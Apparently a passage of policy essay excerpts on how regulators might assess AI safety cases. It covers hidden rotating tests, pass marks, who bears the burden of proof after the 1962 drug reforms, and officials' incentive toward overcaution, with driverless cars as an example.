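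For AI models, it might be sensible to let developers write most of the safety case while an outside body runs a smaller set of tests that the developers haven't seen. Using the same tests for every developer would make results comparable, and changing the tests regularly would make them harder to prepare for. Someone would still have to choose a pass mark, which public officials dislike doing. In one survey that May cites, only 20% of the officials who help write building codes were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life. A reviewer can avoid stating a number by judging each case separately, but every approval still accepts some level of risk, and developers will try to work out what it is.

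*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists the burden of proving compliance as one of the features that make outcome rules differ so much in practice. Who bears that burden may matter more than who writes the test. After 1962, weak evidence about a drug's benefits kept the drug off the market instead of protecting the company, so companies paid for trials they could previously have skipped.

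Giving officials the power to reject a product puts pressure on them to be too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to answer to a congressional committee, while one who delays a good drug is rarely blamed for the deaths it would have prevented. Peltzman's critics reduced his estimate of the cost but did not remove this pressure. A regulator of driverless cars would face it too, since the family of someone killed by a robot taxi would know whom to blame, but nobody could identify the people who would have survived if safer cars had arrived a year earlier.
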